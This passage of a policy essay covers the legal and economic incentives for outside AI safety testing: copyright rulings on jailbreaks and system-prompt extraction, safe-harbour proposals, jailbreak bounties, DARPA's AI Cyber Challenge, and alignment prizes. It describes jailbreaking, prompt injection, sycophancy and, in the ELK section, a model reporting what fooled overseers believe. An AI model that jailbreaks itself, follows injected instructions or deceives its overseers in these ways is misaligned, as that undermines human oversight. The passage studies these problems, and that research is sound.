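Most district courts have held that someone who logs in with a valid password does not circumvent the password system, even without permission to use it. Perlmutter reasoned that a researcher who opens a second account under a different credit card is in the same position. Usage limits aren't access controls because they only require users to slow down, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write software that waits and retries.

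Her view of jailbreaks matters most for safety research. She thought a jailbreak did not disable or bypass a chatbot's safeguards in the legal sense, because it goes through the same filters as any other prompt and happens to get a different result. Those safeguards let through an almost endless variety of prompts without requiring a key.

Perlmutter was also concerned that an unnecessary exemption might lead people to infer that the same research was illegal without one. The supporters' draft was also flawed because it covered tests on a system only with the permission of its owner or operator, while their complaints were about companies that refused permission.

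The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, agreed with her about accounts and usage limits but supported an exemption. It thought that jailbreaking a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer adds to each conversation, probably did break the law. This is the strongest case for applying Section 1201 to a jailbreak, because the instructions are a text that someone wrote and the developer has trained the model to withhold them. NTIA also argued that Section 1201 could deter researchers who were already breaking a contract, because its penalties might be higher than those for breach of contract.

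The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to confirm that common testing techniques were legal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the answer, as did HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. Supporters got a favourable reading of the law, which a researcher can show to a nervous university. But the Register's opinion does not bind a court, and she repeatedly limited it to the evidence before her. An exemption would have given researchers firmer protection against a Section 1201 claim.

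### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

Even with an exemption, a company could have closed a researcher's account. A provider's terms of service are a contract that commonly forbids users to bypass safety measures, and the company can enforce it by suspending the account without going to court. The researcher may then lose access needed for unrelated projects, so the threat of suspension can deter testing even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

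Federal hacking law is another risk, though a smaller one than it used to be. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break that law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has also been not to prosecute good-faith security research. A researcher who returns under a new name after a ban is at greater risk, because the company has withdrawn its permission. Perlmutter's view that returning this way does not violate Section 1201 would not be a defence under the hacking law.

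In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The second is necessary because a company that has only promised not to sue testers can still ban them.

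In practice, a researcher testing for nerve-agent recipes can be hard to tell from a person who wants one, because both may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. They did not want developers alone to choose the researchers, because a company might favour those who were unlikely to embarrass it. Some companies already gave selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues considered those programmes too small and too dependent on the companies.

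Developers have some good reasons to resist. Vetting costs money and will sometimes fail, and a public promise gives malicious users something to cite when the company closes their accounts. Perlmutter had similar reservations about authorising tests on other people's servers, including the risk of abuse and the cost of running large numbers of prompts, which might make it harder for a company to offer free or cheap services.

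These objections are weaker against a safe harbour with limits. A company could cap the number of free prompts, or require researchers to report a working nerve-agent jailbreak privately before publishing anything about it. But a company that invites scrutiny will probably see more bad news about its model than its competitors see about theirs, and customers may conclude that its model is worse. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to go first, as the carmakers did with exhaust controls.

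A safe harbour also does not address the other ways a company can obstruct outside tests. The academics complained to the U.S. Copyright Office that companies changed models without notice during a study, did not say which model a product used, and removed technical outputs that researchers had relied on. Solving those problems would require active help from the company.

### Paying for flaws

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its product. Software companies have long used bounties for security flaws, and *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway and colleagues, 2022) examined whether they could work for AI's social harms. Twitter had tried this in 2021, when it published its code for cropping users' photographs and offered a top prize of $3,500 for finding harms in it. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the system tended to favour faces that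 looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

Such a programme gives researchers permission to test and some pay. But the company decides which flaws qualify and has no commercial reason to pay more than a flaw would cost it. The reward therefore doesn't reflect the benefit to outsiders and other developers, even though the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass each report to every developer it might concern. Sharing reports would help with the spillover between companies, but somebody would still have to pay the researchers.

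### What has changed since the refusal

Companies have opened more of their safeguards to outside testers, usually on their own terms. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's testers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Secrecy is reasonable for such a jailbreak, but it means the public learns about the weakness only if the company agrees. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour promise for good-faith AI research, which companies can choose to adopt.

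Europe has come closest to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agreed to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not endangering the public. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. The companies set the criteria for access, so the code does not protect everyone with an account.

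Congress has done less. In May 2024, Senator Warner and a Republican colleague introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have improved the tracking of AI security flaws and given researchers a place to test models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and it would not have stopped companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee, according to Techdirt's *copyright office* page. If the bill becomes law, future decisions on exemptions could depend more on who is president, because the Register's advice strongly influences them.

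The next three-year review is under way. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin asked to renew the existing security research exemption. The Register intends to recommend keeping every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office has sorted the proposals for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence, and new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Any supporter of an exemption for AI research would need an example of a specific project that somebody abandoned because of Section 1201, which the 2024 group lacked.

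### Legal risk or lack of reward

Such a project is hard to find even if many exist, because researchers who drop an idea on a lawyer's advice seldom announce it. The Register noted that researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without apparent trouble, but this sample leaves out the people who gave up. Still, the supporters had good reason to look for an example and did not produce one. Section 1201 itself probably deters little AI research, especially now that the Register has said most of the usual techniques fall outside it.

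Account suspensions probably matter more. Longpre and colleagues observed that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could download them and run them on their own computers, where nobody could cut off their access. Suspensions may therefore move some research away from closed models, even if the total amount stays much the same. Scientists made a similar choice when DuPont restricted its mice and others were easier to get. This shift is a loss for AI safety because testing a downloadable model may reveal little about the filters around a closed one.

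How much a safe harbour would help depends on the cost of the test. Suppose a jailbreak study costs a researcher $20,000 and is worth $25,000 to her in future grants and reputation. A 5% chance of losing $200,000 in a lawsuit adds an expected cost of $10,000, so she drops the study. With a safe harbour she would go ahead. Now suppose a trial of whether a chatbot helps volunteers with laboratory work costs $200,000 and is also worth only $25,000 to her. Even with a safe harbour, she won't run it unless somebody else pays.

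## A prize that required open release: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Between 2023 and 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software without human help. The contest dealt with the security of everyday programs rather than AI models, so it was not alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It is relevant here because it combined large prizes with an open-release rule, and because researchers have since checked what became of the released tools.

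Much of the world's infrastructure runs on open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. Volunteers write a lot of it and seldom have money for security tools. The hospitals and power companies that depend on their code can each wait for someone else to pay for those tools.

### The money and its conditions

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) provided for three rounds of prizes.

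| Round | Prizes | What a team had to do | Open release required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business contest, March 2024 | $1 million each for seven companies | Submit a convincing plan | No |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | $2 million each for seven teams | Finish in the top seven | Yes |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | Finish in the top three | Yes |

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the contest, reports that the semifinal cut 42 teams to seven. Some of the people who wrote it work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, or at Kudu Dynamics, which helped to run the contest.

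DARPA also gave each finalist team $100,000 of cloud computing for development, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits for their AI models, according to DARPA (2025). In the final round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models.

A team that accepted the $2 million had to publish both its semifinal and its final system within two weeks of the final, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences count as open source. The requirement covered any AI models the team had trained for the contest. It did not cover commercial products from other companies, so teams could build on models such as Claude. It also excluded intellectual property from before the contest, so a security company could enter without releasing its existing technology.

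If a finalist missed the deadline, DARPA could publish the finalist's system, because finalists had to hand over their source code to compete. This gave DARPA some protection against a winner who preferred to keep the invention, as John Hyatt did with celluloid.

### How the scoring worked

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Depending on the task, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program or six hours to check a recent change to one. The final ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems.

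A system could earn points in four ways, set out in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). An input that reliably crashed the program proved that a flaw existed and earned up to 2 points. A patch, meaning a change to the code that removed the flaw, earned up to 6. The organisers also sent out reports of supposed flaws, some of them false, and a system earned up to 1 point for judging a report correctly. These points shrank steadily as time passed, because the organisers multiplied them by

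$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{time left}}{2 \times \text{time allowed}}$$

A submission at the start therefore earned full points, and one at the deadline earned half.

The fourth way to earn points was to link findings about the same flaw. Linking a proof to the right patch earned a bonus of half their combined points, and linking them to one of the organisers' reports could add 3 more. A wrong link turned the bonus into a deduction of the same size.

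Finally, the organisers multiplied the total for each task by

$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system proves a flaw immediately, for 2 points, and patches it halfway through the allotted time, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. The link between them earns half of 6.5, or 3.25, which brings the total to 9.75. If the system also submits three patches that fix nothing, only half of its six submissions are accurate, the multiplier is 0.94 and the score falls to 9.1. With nine useless patches the multiplier is 0.68 and the score is 6.7. A few mistakes cost very little, but flooding the organisers with guesses was expensive.

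A bad patch could also score worse than no patch. A system that proves a flaw immediately earns 2 points for the proof alone. If it also links the proof to a patch that doesn't remove the flaw, the patch earns nothing and the system loses 1 point for the link. The remaining point shrinks to 0.8 because only one of the three submissions, the proof, is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers chose the weights according to how much each submission would help the software's maintainers. A proof shows maintainers that they have a problem, but somebody still has to write the patch. A correct patch solves the problem, but maintainers lose time on an incorrect one.

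The accuracy rule decided second place. Before penalties, the security company Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished third and received $1.5 million less than Trail of Bits.

A sponsor can largely automate a contest like this because a computer can check whether a program crashes, whereas prizes for alignment research have had to rely on expert judges. But the automatic checks missed many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple AI repair agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Of the patches that had passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches prevented the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. The contest's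 own systems mostly did better, but incorrect patches were still common.

### What the systems found

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Published percentages differ because DARPA changed the total number of planted flaws. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the day of the announcement, give a total of 70, or 77% found and 61% repaired. After further review, the organisers reduced the total to 63, and DARPA corrected its article to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also use 63. The corrected article in one place describes the 68% as a share of the flaws teams found, but it is a share of all 63; teams repaired about 80% of the flaws they found.

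In the semifinal the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. They improved by the final, though the rounds used different flaws and gave teams very different budgets.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams repaired 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them repaired. The difference is probably due to further checking after the announcement.

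DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous because the slides count every proof, patch, report judgement and link as a separate success, and several teams often found the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final round, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count, excluding prize money.

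It is also hard to tell how much of the performance was new. Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing, a standard technique that tests a program with many automatically generated inputs, on the same 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions. Fuzzing alone found 34 of them, and the two simple repair agents between them correctly fixed 36. The contest's systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, most likely because AI models could work out from the code which inputs would reach the flaws.

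Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Much of its lead came from keeping its system running, as the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The prize rewarded good engineering as much as invention, though the engineering was specific to the competition's environment.

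### Published code that outsiders could not easily run

Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven had published theirs, as promised. But in March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable except by the teams that had built them. Every system depended on the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed.

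Each team had written its own software for the same routine jobs, such as limiting what the system spent on AI models and testing its patches. When an AI company changes how programs connect to its models, someone has to update each team's version separately.

The winning system, Atlantis, depends on the cloud. It needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it sends commands to Microsoft's cloud service while it runs.

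The teams built each system as one piece, so a researcher can't combine one team's tool for finding flaws with another team's better tool for repairing them without rewriting one of the tools. This design also makes it hard to find out which techniques worked.

DARPA's rules helped create the second barrier by requiring every team to install its system in Microsoft's cloud and offering no points for a version that ran on an ordinary computer. In the slides for its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Trail of Bits told potential users that the contest version of its system "isn't terribly user friendly".

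"Largely unusable" is a little too strong. Chin and colleagues' own comparison lists three teams that had released standalone versions since the contest and a fourth that had published instructions for running its system locally. Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech and were presenting their own remedy, which gave them a reason to stress the problem. But outsiders still could not run Atlantis, the system DARPA had paid the most for, without rebuilding the cloud set-up.

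Their remedy is a free framework, also called OSS-CRS, that handles the routine jobs and lets tools from different teams exchange results. They moved three of Atlantis's flaw-finding parts into it, which took about one person-day for one part, about three for another and a little over four for the last. They left out some secondary components, including one that had produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

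They then ran the new version on eight open-source projects, limiting each run to one computer, 24 hours and $50 of AI model use. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. When they wrote, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six. This is a small trial of one team's system, but it shows that Atlantis's methods can work without 20 machines.

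About eight person-days is very little compared with $29.5 million in prizes, although the eight days exclude the work of building the framework, and an outsider would have needed longer. The contest gave nobody a reason to do this work. The worked example in the first section assumed that a free tool costs nothing to use. Suppose instead that each of the ten small users, who would gain $1 million from the safety tool, first has to spend $1.5 million to get it running. None of them will, so open release does nothing for them. Somebody could create $10 million of benefit by spending $3 million on a version that installs easily, but no small user would spend $3 million to gain $1 million, so the original problem recurs after the tool is released.

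A sponsor could address this by withholding part of each prize until someone outside the team, using an ordinary computer and the team's written instructions, has run the system on a program it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track with tight computing limits, and that organisers work with maintainers from the start to plan how the tools will fit into their work. Either approach would probably lower the systems' peak performance. That seems a good trade for a public sponsor, because few maintainers can afford to run the highest-performing versions.

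### Paying for use

After the final, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million to pay finalists for applying their systems to important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they dealt with the software's maintainers.

By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, or exactly $10,000 per flaw. The total is far more than 30 projects could have earned at $10,000 each, so the cap presumably applied to each team separately.

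The fund was less than 5% of the size of the main prizes, yet it led to the discovery of several times as many real flaws as the final. This suggests that once a tool exists, a modest payment for using it can help find many more flaws. It does not show that DARPA should have paid only for use, because the main contest had already paid for the tools.

The fund also left $570,000 unspent, and it isn't clear why. Maintainers may have been too busy to work with more teams, or the teams may have had better-paid work. Operators of critical infrastructure were slow to adopt the tools, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some believed their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission inside their organisations.

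Paying teams to use their own systems also doesn't ensure that other people can use them, because a team can earn the money with code that only it understands. The scheme therefore led teams to find flaws but gave them little reason to write a manual.

Sponsors' choice of what to pay for matters more now that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's public figures in June 2026 listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects and only 97 patched, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Some of the unpatched flaws had been reported only recently, but maintainers were struggling to keep up. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month but was getting roughly 70 by August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions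 Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Rewarding every flaw found would add to that pile of bug reports. DARPA was right to give repairs three times as many points as findings, and a payment for use could go further by requiring that a maintainer accept the repair. Companies have begun to pay for checking and repair. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. In June 2026 OpenAI began a scheme with Trail of Bits in which security researchers check the findings and then help maintainers write and test patches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

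### Prizes that worked partly as grants

DARPA paid most of the money early, so contestants had to fund less of their own work than is usual for a prize. The seven small businesses each received $1 million for a plan of at most 20 pages, before they had shown a working system. Although these payments were legally prizes, in practice they were grants. Judges scored the plans mainly on feasibility and technical approach, much as they would a grant application, and Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) described the money as funding for companies to take part.

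The semifinal payments were part prize and part grant. Teams earned them by performance, but Defense One (2024) reported that the $2 million was for teams "to continue their work", and the finalists had a year to improve their systems before the next test. In all, $21 million of the $29.5 million, or 71%, was due before the final. Trail of Bits won money at every stage, for a total of $6 million, and received half of it before the final began.

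DARPA chose its small businesses from proposals, which were much like the aircraft drawings that Charles Hitch had complained about. But it paid them a fixed amount and then made them compete against teams it had not funded, which limited the damage if a company had promised more than it could deliver. Winners could spend their prize money as they liked, so DARPA had less control than it would have had under an ordinary research contract. CyberScoop reported that the top three teams planned to put most of their winnings back into research or look for ways to sell the technology.

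Even with this combination, most of the 35 teams eliminated in the semifinal received no payment and had to cover their own costs. The open-release rule did not apply to any of the eliminated teams' systems, so a small business could take the first $1 million, miss the final and keep its work private. DARPA might have asked for at least a published description in return.

We can't know which companies stayed away because of the open-release rule. All seven qualifying teams accepted it, and it did not stop them from doing business. Theori now sells security checks using its system, Xint, while Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software. Customers will pay for expert staff and a maintained tool even if an older version is free.

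The contest may have brought these tools forward by only a year or two. By May 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had started their own programmes for finding software flaws, without a public prize. Companies have less reason to fund work on catastrophic risks, so a prize for that work would be more likely to produce something that would not otherwise have been made.

### Whether attackers gain

The released tools are dual-use, because an input that crashes a program shows an attacker where the weakness is. Turning a crash into a working attack usually takes more effort, which the contest did not reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think defenders gain more than attackers, because the systems also write fixes.

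That argument depends on repairs reaching users. An attacker needs only one flaw and no one's help, but a defender has to find the flaw, get a maintainer to accept the patch and wait for everyone to install it. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The Atlantic Council cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reported that OpenAI decided in June 2026 to offer its most permissive security model only to verified defenders.

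The contest's systems probably added less to the danger than those models did. They rely mainly on commercial AI models, which attackers could already try to use directly, and a provider can cut off a customer it catches misusing them. But because the released code is hard to run, it may help attackers before it helps defenders. A hostile government can easily spare a few engineers for a fortnight to get Atlantis working on its own computers, while a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends can't.

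## Prizes for AI alignment research

DARPA could score most of its contest automatically, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an AI system is aligned. Sponsors of alignment research have held contests anyway. Four contests between 2017 and 2025 picked winners in different ways and together paid about $640,000, roughly 2% of DARPA's prize money.

| Contest | What it rewarded | How the sponsor chose winners | Paid | Entries | Later use |
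|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Any good idea about alignment | The organisers' judgement | $60,000 | About 100 in four rounds | The first winning essay became a paper |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Ways to train an AI to report what it knows | Researchers' judgement, guided by a list of known objections | $274,000 | 197 | Work on the problem went on, but no winning idea is known to have solved it |
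| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | Tasks that larger models do worse | Tests on several companies' models, then reviewers | $55,000 of a possible $250,000 | 99 | Google researchers retried the tasks on a larger model |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | New safety tests | A panel of judges | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | Government institutes and Anthropic have used one winner |

### Ideas that only experts can judge

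The AI Alignment Prize had the loosest rules. Its organisers asked for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas and accepted blog posts. The first round drew more than 40 entries, and the organisers tripled the planned prize money to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018). Scott Garrabrant won the $5,000 first prize for an essay classifying the ways Goodhart's law can operate. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Within months, he and a colleague had turned the essay into a paper.

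It is hard to tell how much of the winning work the prize caused. Four of the six first-round winners already worked at two institutes that studied such questions. But in a comment under the announcement, Garrabrant said his essay had sat in his drafts for months, one-fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it otherwise. A few thousand dollars and a deadline seem to have been enough to get an inexpensive essay finished, but the money would not have paid for a year of research.

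Later rounds attracted 37, 12 and 10 entries, and the organisers stopped. LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest, lists two causes: the prize lacked prestige, and running it took too much of the organisers' time. (Its page gives the total paid as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

Paul Christiano, who had funded that prize, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that ran the second contest, on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In an example of the problem, an AI guards a diamond and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the room with the diamond in it, so the people watching still see a diamond. To predict the video correctly, the AI must model what the thief is doing, so its internal state contains the information that the diamond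 is gone.

They want to train a second program, which ARC calls the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way is to ask about many cases where people know the answer and reward the reporter for being right. But two different reporters would get full marks: one that translates what the AI knows, and one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person has been fooled, and those cases can't go into the training data because nobody knows to label them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that the training doesn't favour true answers over answers the questioner believes are true. ARC worries that it may even favour the second reporter, because training tends to favour whatever is simpler, and imitating a person may be simpler than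 translating an alien model of the world.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant had to describe a training method that survived every objection ARC had already published, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it. The method did not have to be a solution. This rule made the judging less arbitrary than in the first contest. One group of entries used the fact that the world changes gradually. If the thief raises the screen a little faster each time, at some point it goes up between two camera frames and the human viewer stops noticing. An honest reporter would give almost the same answers before and after that point, while the imitator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", so the entries proposed penalising sudden switches. ARC answered that the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is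 a tiny change in the AI's state but corresponds to a huge change in the world, and in that case an honest reporter would switch suddenly too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that offered $5,000 for proposals that cleared its bar and up to $50,000 for a promising idea it had not considered. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000, which is a fair indication that the entries did not go far beyond what ARC already knew. ARC was surprised by their number and quality, but said that most explored approaches it had also considered. A major purpose of the contest was to draw new people into the problem, and 197 proposals was a good result by that standard.

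ARC's later research on formalizing the presumption of independence came from its own programme. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes another group's interest in the problem. Neither ARC's page nor EleutherAI's credits a prize-winning proposal.

Expert judging is slow and can be inconsistent, and this contest had both problems. If each proposal took two hours to assess, all 197 would occupy one researcher for about ten weeks, and anyone able to judge such work could otherwise be doing it. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes.

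The second drawback is that entrants write for the judges. ARC said in its rules that it was most interested in methods that look at the structure of a model rather than only its behaviour, and that it would hold other methods to a higher standard. This guidance was helpful, and ARC may well have been right, but an entrant who disagreed had good reason to keep quiet and submit the kind of method ARC preferred.

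### Failures that anyone can measure

The Inverse Scaling Prize relied much more on measurement. Language models usually get better as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The organisers wanted tasks where the opposite happens, because the industry's usual methods may not fix a flaw that grows with scale. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 winning tasks. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models tend to correct it. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value.

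The organisers took sensible precautions against Goodhart's law. Contestants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entry could not win by exploiting a quirk of one company's models. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions to check the labels, because anyone could have produced inverse scaling by swapping the labels on a true-or-false quiz.

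Even so, a weak task got through, a test of logical inference in which the right answer to every question was "Yes". Most models scored close to either 100% or 0%, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this probably reflects the imbalance. A model that switched from favouring "Yes" to favouring "No" would fall from near 100% to near 0% without getting any worse at logic.

The contest offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The organisers gave 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no others. They said that many tasks showed the downward trend but did not sufficiently demonstrate that failing the task would matter in the real world. Most of the prize money depended on demonstrating this, so it was not awarded.

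The trend often reversed when a larger model was tested. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, performance on the four tasks that had kept declining also levelled off or recovered.

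Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier task that distracts some models. Asked what a beagle is *not*, a small model guesses, a medium one does the easier task of saying what a beagle is and answers "dog", and a large one accounts for the "not". They did not test this hypothesis. The recovery in performance was also incomplete. On several tasks the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest, and McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4, then the newest model, did well on some tasks and poorly on others.

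The $55,000 was not wasted, since the tasks led researchers to discover that such trends can reverse. But a sponsor who had paid a large sum for a permanent flaw in language models would mostly have been disappointed within about a year. One of the four stubborn tasks concerned prompt injection, a lasting problem in which a model mistakenly follows instructions contained in text it is supposed to process.

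The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, ran SafeBench, a contest for AI safety tests, with money from Schmidt Sciences. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly a test assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could run it. One winner dealt with prompt injection. Another, Cybench, is a set of 40 hacking tasks that the American and British government AI institutes and Anthropic had already used by the time of the announcement in April 2025. All the winners' papers, code and data are public.

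Of the four contests, SafeBench has the clearest record of practical use, partly because a test, unlike an idea, is a finished tool. But CAIS accepted any test released after the contest opened in March 2024, whether or not it was built for the contest. Invariant Labs had already released AgentDojo, its prompt-injection test, and presented it at a major conference before it won. Its builders may have had the prize in mind, or they may have been paid for something they would have built anyway.

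### When a safety score measures something else

SafeBench paid for safety tests rather than for high scores on them. This was wise because a developer can often raise a safety score without making a model safer. In July 2024, while the contest was open, CAIS researchers and others published *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), in which they studied how often models might do well on safety tests simply because they are more capable.

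Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to summarise each language model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning as a single capability score. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

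| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

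For comparison, two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68. This suggests that the first three tests measured capability about as well as tests built to do so. A company could train a larger model, report a better score and call it progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". In the last two rows, the more capable models behaved worse, which is a different and more worrying problem.

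A prize's scoring formula can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96, because it rewards correct answers as well as well-calibrated confidence. A sponsor who paid for a better Brier score would mostly be paying for accuracy, which AI companies would pursue without a prize.

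The correlation matters a great deal for a prize, because the sponsor's money achieves nothing if scores will rise with the next generation of models anyway. A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is useless, since a model that understands moral norms is presumably less likely to break them by accident, and the first section described safety work that makes products better. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

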